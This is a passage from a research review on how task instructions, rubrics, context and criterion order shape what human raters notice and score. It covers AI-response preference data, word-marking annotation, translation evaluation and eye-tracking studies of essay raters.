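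A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect on how well choices fitted the regret model, and its effect on the learned reward was mixed. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people consider both the points on the path and where the vehicle ended up. This wording didn't significantly move choices in that direction, but it did significantly move them towards the regret model. Even people who choose a wording carefully may not be able to predict how others will interpret it.

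Rewording the question was the weakest of the three methods the researchers tried. Raters' choices changed more clearly when the researchers displayed each path's points or regret, or trained raters to calculate it. Training raters to count points made their choices follow the points model more closely but produced a worse learned reward, so getting raters to follow an instruction does not guarantee better training data.

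People knew the rules and could see both paths in full, so they didn't need to notice anything new; the question set the criterion for judging the paths. People's judgments can also change when they believe they are training a machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own opinions to teach a system the norms they wanted it to follow.

### Marking the important words

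Asking people to mark words comes closer to showing what they noticed. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mark words in 100 short film reviews and 100 multiple-choice questions. The workers knew whether each review was positive or negative and which answer to each question was correct, and they marked the words that mattered for that sentiment or answer.

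The researchers chose the workers by hand, because many of those with good approval records had marked words at random in an earlier trial. Three people marked each text under each of seven instructions:

| Instruction | Words marked in reviews | Words marked in questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Words critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 43% |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
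| Parts critical for predicting the answer | 38% | 36% |
| Parts that support the answer, with examples of short markings | 36% | 33% |
| Parts that support the answer, with examples of longer phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence in the answer | 21% | 20% |

The choice between "support" and "critical" had no consistent effect. People marked fewer individual words as critical in the reviews but more in the questions. "Parts" didn't reliably lead to longer markings than "words" either. The examples had a clearer effect. People who saw examples with longer phrases marked more words than people who saw examples with short markings.

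The instruction about removing words reduced marking the most. Common words such as "the" and "is" made up 10% of people's markings under this instruction, compared with 16% to 28% under the others. On the reviews, people given this instruction also agreed with each other more than those given any other. Examples changed how much people marked but didn't increase agreement. These differences in agreement mostly disappeared on the questions, where people tended to mark similar words whichever instruction they were given.

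These differences can affect later research because developers compare such markings with the output of programs that try to identify which words influenced a language model's decision. One method, Integrated Gradient, had an agreement score of 0.47 with people who had considered removing words, but 0.34 with people who had seen examples of longer phrases. A simpler method, Gradient, scored 0.42 and 0.41, so the instruction to the workers determined which method looked better.

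The design suggests that the workers may have noticed the same words under different instructions. They had to give every word a 1 or a 0, so they had some reason to consider all of them. A person could read "one of the best films of the year" the same way both times but mark the whole phrase under one instruction and only "best" under another. Chiang and Lee suggest that the words people marked when considering removal were mostly a subset of those marked under other instructions. If so, asking about removal mainly made people stricter about what counted as important.

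The same problem would arise with factual errors. Raters asked to mark any false statement would probably mark more errors than raters asked to mark only those serious enough to affect their choice, even if both groups had noticed the same ones. To measure what raters notice, researchers would need to vary the instruction for the original task, then give all raters the same marking instruction.

### Rules, longer explanations and pictures

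*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) used the legal distinction between rules and standards to test how specific instructions should be. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, which leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it. In the experiment, 307 people labeled images using full rules, incomplete rules or standards, and some in each group could earn a bonus for accuracy.

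People with rules were 14% more accurate than people with standards, whereas the bonus raised accuracy by only 3%. Those with rules also reported trouble with fewer images. The group with both rules and the bonus was the most accurate and took an average of 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the group with standards and no bonus.

People may have taken longer because they were looking more closely, or because they were checking the image against the rule. People with a standard may also have seen the same things in the images as people without one, but used a different threshold when labelling them. If the rules determined which labels the researchers counted as correct, people without the rules were at a disadvantage however carefully they looked. An instruction to penalise every incorrect date would probably make raters' scores more consistent than an instruction to consider accuracy,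 but it wouldn't necessarily help them find the incorrect dates.

*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about detection. In the study, 708 crowdworkers and 156 professional annotators marked medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Some received a short written instruction, some a longer one with counterexamples and unusual cases, and some the longer one with pictures.

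The researchers scored each marking by how much it overlapped with a reference, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They called a score of 0 a severe error, which happened when a person missed the instrument altogether or marked the wrong thing.

The longer text alone made no significant difference, even though professional annotators had said in a survey that detailed descriptions help. Adding pictures cut the odds of a severe error by 63% compared with the short text, but did not significantly improve how accurately people marked an instrument once they had identified it. The pictures helped mainly with difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping objects.

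Rädsch and colleagues therefore provide the strongest evidence among these experiments that an instruction can affect whether people find something. Without the pictures, some people may still have seen the object but not realised that it counted as an instrument. The pictures also supplied new information, so the experiment doesn't show that rewording alone would help. Who did the work mattered more than the instruction. The odds of a severe error for professionals were 0.09 times those for crowdworkers.

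For text, the closest equivalent to a picture is probably a sample response with its errors pointed out. Bai and colleagues included one in their longer instructions, but they didn't test whether it helped. The results for surgical images suggest that such an example could help raters more than another paragraph about the importance of accuracy.

### Opinions formed during the task

Wording may change raters' answers because some raters have no settled preference before they answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in the data developers use to train language models. They draw on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, or form one from whatever the question brings to mind. People make different choices when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two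 mean the same thing.

The answer format can also matter. People sometimes choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher score when rating each on a numerical scale. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the pattern of answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable opinions in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to measurement problems such as confusion about the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

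One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange of greetings. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were. In 281 comparisons of prompts that meant the same thing, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The instruction to raters stayed the same, so this is evidence of unstable ratings but not of an effect of instructions.

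The 44 cases from PRISM can't show how common such preferences are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. When they compared all the identical or very similar items that the same person scored, about 20% of the differences were at least 15 points. The classification also depended heavily on the subject of the exchange. The researchers assumed that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting, while a question about a role model is something people can form an opinion about. A careless rater could fall into either category.

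Ghafouri and colleagues reply that carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they also occur among people who pass attention checks. This is some evidence against carelessness, but someone can pass a check and lose concentration later. They also argue that the inconsistency isn't just random noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

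A preference formed on the spot can still be useful. Raters usually haven't seen the responses before, so they have to form an opinion while reading. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably learn from. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The higher agreement for "much better" than for "slightly better" after three days fits this view.

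Asking raters the same question again can't reveal every problem with its wording. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently and still disagree with the other. Defining the word might make their answers more similar without changing what either notices in a response.

The question of whether Response A contains a false statement about 1900 has a correct answer however the researcher words it, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Whether the error outweighs A's friendlier explanation is less clear, and a rater might well not decide until she has to choose.

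## Does naming a criterion make raters notice it more, and other things less?

Suppose a project that has only asked raters "which response is better?" adds a rubric that lists accuracy and clarity. Raters may then catch more factual errors, because they have a reason to look for them, but fewer faults of other kinds. For example, a rater who is busy checking dates might not notice that a friendly analogy is slightly condescending.

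Either effect could occur without the other. A rater who slows down to check the facts might notice the condescension too. Or the list might not help raters catch errors, because they were already trying to, but still draw their attention away from tone. Attentional sets like those in the gorilla experiment make both effects plausible. However, most of the experiments with raters concern only the first, and several of the best known used language models that are now years out of date.

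### Errors that raters missed when asked about them

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) paid online workers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group checked each response for a list of errors, then gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. These raters were explicitly told to say whether the response was factually incorrect, and to use Wikipedia or Google to check. Another group gave only the overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important.

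In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in different styles. They also carefully annotated 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style the model was told to use | Raters found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---:|---:|
| No particular style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
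| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words and simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every response the raters marked was wrong, they caught only about a fifth of the faulty responses in the ordinary style and about a tenth in the assertive style. They marked fewer errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive ones. A confident tone seems to make raters less alert to errors, and so less likely to question Response A's claim about 1900.

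The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers annotated 300 responses across five styles, probably about 60 per style, so 20.3% and 24.6% would be about 12 and 14 responses. They also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased.

The raters' figures may also understate what individuals noticed. In the first experiment, the researchers collected four judgments of each response and kept the most common answer. They used a similar procedure in the second. If only one rater in four spotted an error, the response would count as having none.

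Pay may explain some of the misses. Workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes reading two responses, answering seven yes/no questions about each and giving two overall scores. That left little time to look things up on Wikipedia, regardless of the instructions.

Everyone who checked for errors had the same list, so these figures can't show how many errors people would have found without it. The overall scores are a partial test, because only one of the two groups had seen the list. For almost every type of error, that group's scores were more closely related to the errors marked than the other group's were. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for particular errors influenced people's overall judgments.

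The closer match between errors and scores may also have another cause, because in the group with the list, the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. A rater who dislikes a response may mark more errors in it and also score it lower, so the two would match more closely even if the list had no effect. A fairer test would compare both groups' scores with errors that the researchers found themselves. The list hardly affected the average scores, which differed between the two groups by at most 0.13 points for each model.

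The researchers also estimated how much each type of error lowered a response's overall score. A refusal to answer lowered it by 0.95 points and a factual error by only 0.35. These estimates depend on errors that raters had marked, so they leave out most of the errors that nobody spotted. Even the factual errors that raters caught apparently lowered scores only a little. Like the regressions on raters' choices, though, these estimates don't separate noticing an error from minding it.

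### Expertise, error lists and worked examples

Translation researchers have compared overall scores with much more detailed error labels. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators highlight the errors in news translations, categorize each one and label it major or minor. Most major errors counted for five penalty points and most minor ones for one. The researchers used the totals to rank ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English, some by machines and some by people.

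They then compared their rankings with those from an existing evaluation that used overall scores. Its raters were crowdworkers for Chinese and a mix of researchers and translators for German. The correlation between the two sets of rankings was low for German and negative for Chinese.

Who did the judging seems to have mattered more than whether they had a list of errors. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals give each passage a plain score from 0 to 6, and their rankings mostly agreed with those from the detailed marking. For example, linguists had reworded one German translation as freely as they could while keeping it correct. It came last of ten in the existing evaluation and fifth when crowdworkers used the 0–6 scale, but professionals put it third with either method.

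The two professional groups agreed less about individual passages, with a correlation of about 0.5. Having to mark errors may have changed what people noticed in a passage, but each group had only six translators, and any two groups that small would disagree somewhat.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, more directly tested the effect of naming features. People read stories, news articles and recipes and decided whether a person or GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written each one. Without help, they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

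The researchers then recruited new groups of 390 people and gave each group a different kind of help. One received instructions that named repetition and factual accuracy as useful clues, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could be misleading. Another practised on three texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. A third practised on pairs of one human text and one machine text.

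Since half the texts came from a machine, we can work out hits and false alarms from the published results and calculate d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier. These figures are averages across the three kinds of text:

| Help | Machine texts identified | Human texts mistaken for machine texts | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36% | 35% | 0.0 |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 0.1 |
| Practice on single texts | 50% | 39% | 0.3 |
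| Practice on pairs | 50% | 45% | 0.1 |

Naming the useful clues made almost no difference. Practice on single texts raised overall accuracy to 55%. This improvement was statistically significant overall, but not for stories, news or recipes separately. Practice on pairs mainly made people more likely to say a machine had written the text, whether or not it had.

Clark and colleagues also classified 150 comments in which untrained people explained their answers, and 150 from people who had practised on single texts. Remarks about content rose from 25% of comments in the untrained group to 50% in the practised group, while remarks about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. We would expect this if drawing attention to content made people notice it more and form less.

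However, the practice explanations had shown people what a good reason looked like, so they may have learned what to say without reading any differently. The researchers didn't classify comments from the group that received only instructions, so we don't know whether naming the clues alone would have had the same effect. Deciding who wrote a text also differs from judging its quality, since a reader can spot every factual error in a recipe and still wrongly conclude that a careless person wrote it.

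### Telling raters what the user needs

More recent work names criteria that apply to one user, such as a budget or a medical condition. A response to "Is coffee good for you?" may be fine for most people but poor for someone with high blood pressure. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, used language models to write questions and answers that filled in such details, about nine per query on average. Raters who saw this context used it much like a rubric written for one person, first recording whether each response met each requirement, then choosing the better response and giving their reasons.

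The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters had the context. In the second, only the raters had it. In the third, both had it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, with the first-named model's percentage first. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Models | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
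|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

The winner changed for two of the three pairs, but only when the models also had the context and therefore wrote different responses. When only the raters had it, the same model won each pair as before, and the largest change was that Claude's lead over Llama fell from 21 points to 9 as ties became more common. Each figure comes from at most 100 comparisons, so even a shift of ten points could be due to chance.

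When raters had context, the share of their reasons based on surface qualities such as style, tone and length also fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the share based on content rose. Malaviya and colleagues take this as a sign that context helps people rely less on superficial features.

But the researchers counted "context adherence" as a content reason, and raters with context had just spent time checking for it. A rater who would have written "A is clearer" might now write "A fits the user's budget" despite still noticing the clarity. The change in reasons is therefore weak evidence that raters noticed style less.

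### When one judgment affects the next

When one form lists several criteria, a rater's opinion of one quality can also influence her ratings of the others. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and researchers have found it in essay scoring too.

Hosking and colleagues found something similar when they showed raters some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Such responses are irrelevant, but they are no more likely than others to contain factual errors. Although the instructions said that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on factual accuracy, raters marked these responses more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that people quickly judged a response to be bad and then more readily believed that it contained errors. A rater who gives Response A a low score for accuracy may therefore just dislike it, without having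 noticed the mistake about 1900.

One remedy is to give raters a separate task for each criterion. The checklist in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends this, so that one answer doesn't bias another. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition whose organisers collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately for this reason. They drew on earlier findings that scores for different criteria are less correlated when raters give them in separate tasks.

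Raters don't always merge criteria, even without this precaution. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined human scores in existing datasets for six kinds of writing task and found that the correlation between most pairs of criteria was below 0.5. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a conversation was. Raters may have confused the two, but interesting conversations are probably more enjoyable.

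A lower correlation isn't necessarily an improvement either, because careless rating lowers it too. In the standard model of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise at all. Suppose that accuracy and clarity have a true correlation of 0.6. With reliabilities of 0.9, the observed correlation would be 0.54. With reliabilities of 0.5, it would be 0.30, though the raters would be doing a worse job.

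Separate tasks often also involve different people. If one harsh rater scores both accuracy and clarity, her harshness lowers both scores and makes them look related. Giving the two criteria to different raters removes that link without changing what anyone notices. A more informative test would change only the date in Response A and check whether its tone scores change too. If they do, the criteria are affecting each other.

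Separate tasks also take longer, because someone has to read the text again for each criterion. If it takes two minutes to read a pair of responses and 20 seconds to judge each criterion, rating five criteria takes 3 minutes 40 seconds on one form and 11 minutes 40 seconds as separate tasks. The competition's texts were short descriptions of restaurants, so rereading them took little time. For long responses, rereading would take up most of the total time.

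Asking for more detail within a single task also takes more time and money. Hosking and colleagues paid twice as much for error checking as for overall scores. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts judged answers to medical questions for correctness, relevance and communication of risks. They took 239 seconds on average when they rated each answer as a whole and 460 seconds when they rated it in finer detail. They were no more confident in the detailed ratings, but those ratings put the systems in a different order.

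The researchers found that raters could save some of that time by rating only three sentences per answer in detail. These ratings had a correlation above 0.8 with ratings of six sentences. That may be enough for comparing systems, but it would be risky for finding errors, since the false sentence about 1900 might not be among the three.

### Faults that aren't on the list

Researchers could test whether a list of criteria makes raters miss other things by planting a fault in a text that the list doesn't mention, such as a condescending remark. They would give the list to a random half of the raters, then ask all of them whether they noticed the remark. A limited search found no such experiment with people judging long texts, though one may exist. For now, the idea that rubrics narrow what raters notice depends mostly on laboratory experiments and indirect evidence.

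One small clue comes from Freitag and colleagues' list of translation errors, where the category "Other" accounted for only 0.5% of the errors in the German translations and 0.1% in the translations from Chinese. The list was long and designed for the job, so it may have covered nearly everything, but the translators may also have looked mostly for the errors on it.

The study that comes closest to a direct comparison is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers judged responses to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. The researchers had a language model write excellent, good and intermediate responses to each task, which were supposed to differ in qualities such as analytical depth and nuance. The lawyers alternated between two methods. For one task, they scored each response with a detailed rubric that legal experts had written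 for that task. For the next, they saw the responses in pairs and chose the one they preferred.

The lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 67% of the time when they compared pairs, and scored it higher 54% of the time when they used rubrics, counting a tie as half. Comparing a pair took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring a single version took 4.7. Yang and colleagues suggest that because rubrics confine attention to the listed criteria, they may miss qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but find hard to list.

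The lawyers may instead have noticed those qualities but had no way to award points for them. If a rubric awards a point for mentioning a filing deadline, a brilliant memo and a dull one that both mention it get the same point. About three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons between versions were ties, so many criteria did little to separate better work from worse. The researchers didn't count how many unlisted strengths or faults the lawyers noticed.

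The two methods also differed in how lawyers judged the versions. With the rubric, they scored one version at a time, and without it, they compared pairs. People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a score. A fairer test of the rubric would have both groups compare pairs and give only one group the rubric.

The better versions were also usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker version in some pairs to reverse which response was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of these new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better work was associated with length. If that applied to all the comparisons, the 67% would fall to about 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. Longer legal work may be better because it can cover more exceptions. But the lawyers may also have used length as a shortcut, which would help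 explain why they were so quick.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight language models as judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better by choosing between pairs than by using a rubric. The models don't get tired or skip paragraphs to save time, so limited human attention can't be the only reason a rubric does worse. The rubrics probably left out some of what distinguished the versions.

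Machine judges are convenient for testing rubrics because a model can score the same response under hundreds of different wordings, whereas a person remembers the response after scoring it once. But a rubric can affect a model very differently from a person. When Yang and colleagues ignored the points that the rubrics deducted for faults, GPT-5.4's rankings improved substantially but the lawyers' rankings hardly changed. When Malaviya and colleagues gave context only to the judges, the model judges switched their preference from Gemini to GPT-4o, while people continued to prefer Gemini. With that context, the models declared a tie in fewer than 1% of comparisons, and people did so in 9% to 18%.

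A model judge processes every word of a response, so if a new rubric makes it fail to flag a condescending remark, the rubric must have changed how it uses those words. A human rater given the same rubric might miss the remark because she skipped that sentence, or because she was thinking about dates when she read it. Tests on models can suggest which wordings are worth trying with people, but they can't show what those people will notice.

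## What do eye-tracking studies of essay raters show about rubrics?

Like people who rate AI responses, people who score essays in language tests read open-ended writing and score it with a rubric in view, usually after training. Several researchers have tracked essay raters' eyes, which gives a rare record of how people use a rubric while scoring. However, students write the essays, and the raters score them one at a time instead of comparing two.

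The rubrics in this research typically have a column for each criterion and a row for each level of quality. The column for mechanics, which covers spelling, punctuation and layout, might range from many punctuation errors to none.

Winke and Lim (2015) tracked the eye movements of nine native English speakers as they used a rubric with several columns to score 40 essays by learners of English. *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition* (Ballard, 2017) reports that the raters spent the most time looking at organisation, the second column, and nearly as much at content, the first. They looked least at mechanics, the last column, and agreed least on how to score it.

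Winke and Lim suspected a primacy effect, in which people pay more attention to whatever comes first in a list. But the columns on the right also had fewer words and counted for fewer points. In the published version of their rubric, content was worth 30 points out of 100 and mechanics only 5, so raters had good reason to neglect mechanics wherever its column was placed.

### One rubric in two orders

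Ballard directly tested the effect of the order of criteria at Michigan State University. She made every criterion worth 20 points and used columns of fairly similar length, from 89 to 122 words. The standard rubric listed content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics, from left to right. The other rubric had the same text with the columns in reverse order, so vocabulary stayed in the middle.

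Her raters were 31 undergraduates with no experience of scoring essays. One group trained on the standard rubric and used it to score 20 essays by learners of English. Five weeks later, they trained on the reversed rubric and scored the same essays again. The other group started with the reversed rubric. Each training session included a video that covered each criterion for a time proportional to its word count, followed by practice on sample essays.

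While scoring, raters saw the rubric on the eye tracker's screen and read the essays on paper, so the tracker recorded which rubric column they were looking at but not how they read the essays.

Raters in both groups went through the columns from left to right, whatever order the columns were in. On average, they first looked at the leftmost column 108 to 125 seconds after the rubric appeared, and at the rightmost after 167 to 207 seconds.

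A column's position also affected how long raters spent on it. The table shows what share of their time looking at the rubric went to each criterion, calculated from Ballard's averages for the 26 raters with usable recordings.

| Criterion | Standard-first group, standard order | Standard-first group, reversed order | Reversed-first group, standard order | Reversed-first group, reversed order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
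| Content | 23% | 18% | 25% | 19% |
| Organisation | 24% | 22% | 23% | 21% |
| Vocabulary | 19% | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Language use | 21% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Mechanics | 13% | 18% | 12% | 19% |

Content and mechanics swapped first and last place, and each gained about five to seven percentage points when it came first rather than last. Organisation and language use, which swapped second and fourth place, changed by only one to three points. Vocabulary, which stayed third, hardly changed, as we would expect if position caused the other differences.

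The effects were small in absolute terms. One group spent 6.7 seconds per essay on mechanics when it came first and 4.8 when it came last, and the other spent 6.5 and 3.2. The second group's drop was the only one of the ten changes in viewing time that was statistically significant individually. Practice probably explains part of it, because this group spent less time on the rubric as a whole in the second round (26 seconds per essay, down from 34). But position very probably did affect where raters looked, because the change in viewing time differed significantly between criteria in Ballard's overall test, and the shares of viewing time moved in the same direction in both groups.

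Raters also sometimes scored a criterion without looking at its column. The standard-first group did this with mechanics for an average of 2.1 essays out of 20 when mechanics came last and 0.5 when it came first. The other group averaged 3.6 and 2.1. Both groups also skipped content more often when it came last. Position had less effect on the number of separate visits to each column. The only significant change was in the standard-first group, which looked at content about 3.2 times per essay when it came first and 2.5 times when it came last.

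### What raters remembered and valued

Ballard tested whether order affected memory by giving raters a blank rubric and asking them to fill in as many of the descriptions as they could. A day or two after the first training session, the groups did not differ significantly on any criterion. The next table shows how much they recalled five weeks later, before they saw the second rubric.

| Criterion | Trained on standard order | Trained on reversed order | Difference in percentage points |
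|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Content | 33% | 15% | +18 |
| Organisation | 37% | 24% | +13 |
| Vocabulary | 38% | 28% | +10 |
| Language use | 11% | 17% | −6 |
| Mechanics | 55% | 38% | +17 |

If people remember the first columns best, the standard-order group's advantage should shrink from the top of the table to the bottom. It does shrink across four criteria, but this group also remembered much more about mechanics, which it saw last. Only the difference for content was statistically significant, and the standard-order group may have had somewhat better memories overall, which would explain part of that difference.

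The content of the columns seems to have mattered more than their position. Both groups remembered mechanics best, even though it was the last column for one of them. Ballard points out that the mechanics descriptions were short and concrete, and repeated the same phrases with "many", "several" or "no more than a few" errors. Once the groups had trained on both rubrics, they remembered similar amounts of each criterion.

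The evidence that order affected what raters considered important is weaker still. On a scale from 1 to 10, both groups rated organisation as the most important criterion after training, although neither rubric put it first. The groups already differed on the importance of mechanics before seeing a rubric. Raters who would see it last gave it 6.5, and those who would see it first gave it 7.5. After five weeks, the ratings were 6.9 and 7.7, so the later difference is not good evidence of an effect of position. Content got a slightly higher rating from raters who had seen it last (8.4) than from those who had seen it first (8.1).

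The direct test found no significant difference in how the two groups rated the criteria, but Ballard interprets some patterns within the groups as primacy. For example, the standard-first group rated mechanics significantly below organisation, while the reversed-first group did not. However, a difference can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing reliably from each other.

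### Small changes in scores

Ballard examined whether reordering a rubric changes the scores, using a statistical model that separates how harshly raters score each criterion from how good the essays are. In the first round, the groups used different rubrics but did not differ significantly in how harshly they scored any criterion relative to the others. The same was true in the second round.

She also compared the groups when they used the same rubric in different rounds. With the standard rubric, raters who had originally seen mechanics last scored it more leniently than those who had originally seen it first. This was the only significant result among 20 comparisons of individual criteria, and at the usual 5% level we would expect about one by chance.

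When Ballard combined both rounds, raters scored every criterion slightly more harshly with the standard rubric, and the difference was significant for all except vocabulary. In a short summary of the project, Ballard attributes this to a halo effect from the first criterion. Raters tended to be relatively hard on content, so starting with it could have made them stricter.

However, the difference was only about one point out of 100, and there is another possible explanation. Scores rose between the rounds by 4.3 points in the group that moved to the reversed rubric and by 1.8 in the group that moved to the standard one. The results would look the same if the first group had become more lenient with practice than the second, which could easily happen with about 15 people in each group.

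Raters also scored consistently with either rubric. Consistency was at least 0.88 for every criterion, where 1 is perfect. In the first round, it was highest for the leftmost criterion on both rubrics, but only slightly lower for the others.

Ballard suggests that rubric designers put the criteria raters usually neglect in the first column. Her results give some reason to expect raters to look at that column more often, but much less reason to expect their scores to change, at least among raters who have just had three hours of training that covered every criterion.

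### When one score influences the next

A later experiment with newly trained Korean raters tested whether the order of criteria changes the size of the halo effect. Eleven raters scored 30 essays about smoking in restaurants for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They did this three times, at least a week apart, with the criteria in standard, reverse and random order. They saw each essay with one criterion at a time and couldn't change earlier scores.

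Four experienced teachers had already scored the essays, focusing on one criterion per session. Nearly every essay scored higher on some criteria than on others, so a new rater who gave an essay the same score on every criterion was probably overlooking real differences.

The researcher measured how clearly the raters, as a group, scored some criteria more harshly than others. The index, where a higher number means clearer distinctions, was 4.7 with the criteria in their standard order, 4.4 in reverse order and 6.4 in random order. Reversing the order made little difference, which counts against the idea that the first criterion has a special influence on the rest.

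Random order may have helped by separating similar criteria. In both fixed orders, content was next to organisation, and vocabulary was next to language use. A rater who has just praised an essay's vocabulary might let that impression influence her judgement of its grammar, but the impression might fade if she judges the content in between.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The average scores for the criteria never differed by more than about half a point on the seven-point scale. The index also compares averages across all the essays, so it can rise if raters become harsher about one criterion. They did become harsher about organisation in random order, but that doesn't show that they judged each essay's qualities more independently. The researcher also looked for individual raters whose scores were suspiciously uniform and found four in the standard order,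 two in reverse and three in random order, so random order was no better than reverse by that measure.

The experiment didn't track raters' eyes, so it can't show whether order affected how they read the essays. Raters could see the essay again with each new criterion, but may have relied on what they remembered from the first reading.

### Consulting the rubric or examining the essay?

Ballard, like Winke and Lim, measured how long raters looked at each part of a rubric. Looking at a criterion is different from looking for that quality in an essay. A rater might read the description of mechanics and then start searching for punctuation errors, or she might have already noticed several errors and be looking for the score that matches them. Her gaze on the rubric could be the same in both cases.

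Raters may skip a rubric column because they know its contents by heart. Ballard thinks this partly explains why raters skipped the mechanics column, which they remembered best. Raters may look at a column for a long time because they consider the criterion important or because its description is confusing.

Raters first looked at the rubric nearly two minutes after it appeared, although Ballard discounted some earlier glances as accidental. This suggests that they had usually read much of an essay before consulting the rubric. The rubric's order on the screen could therefore have had little effect on their first reading of that essay, though it might have influenced what they went back to check. What they remembered from training could have affected the first reading.

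Ballard's results suggest that if a developer moved accuracy from the last column of a rubric to the first, raters would spend a little longer reading its description and skip it less often. But they could still miss the false claim about 1900. A rater who had already noticed the claim might only need to glance at the rubric to decide how many points to deduct.

Researchers have since used eye tracking to study how people score other kinds of language performance, including speech and interpreting. Han, Zheng and colleagues, in *Raters’ scoring process in assessment of interpreting*, recorded the eye movements of 35 people using an analytic rubric to assess interpreting, and also collected the raters' own accounts of the process. Raters mainly listen to these performances, so eye tracking can show which criterion they consulted but not which mistakes they heard.

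Eye tracking can reveal more when the work being rated is written. *Modeling rater cognition in translation assessment* is about raters of translations, and *Raters' Cognitive Processes in ESL Read-to-Write Integrated Writing* is about raters of essays that students write after reading other texts. In both tasks, raters may need to compare the writing with its source. If a rater looks from a mistranslated sentence to the original and back, she is probably checking the translation. A look at the word "accuracy" in a rubric is much weaker evidence that she is checking it.

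### Ten teachers reading the same essay

Eckstein, Casper and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of L2 Student Writing*, tracked how raters read the essay itself. Five teachers of first-year composition and five teachers of English as a second language read a 339-word essay by a Mandarin-speaking student about his background as a writer. They saw the rubric on the screen before and after the essay, but not beside it. The rubric called for a single score out of 12, based on rhetoric, organisation, word choice and grammar.

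The researchers had marked parts of the essay that illustrated each of these criteria, such as phrases that supported its argument and words with grammatical errors. They then compared how the two groups read those parts.

| Measure | Composition teachers | Second-language teachers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rhetorical phrases skipped on first reading | 28% | 52% |
| Grammatical errors skipped on first reading | 47% | 71% |
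| Time spent on all marked phrases | 44 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Share of that time spent on grammatical errors | 33% | 24% |
| Average score out of 12 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

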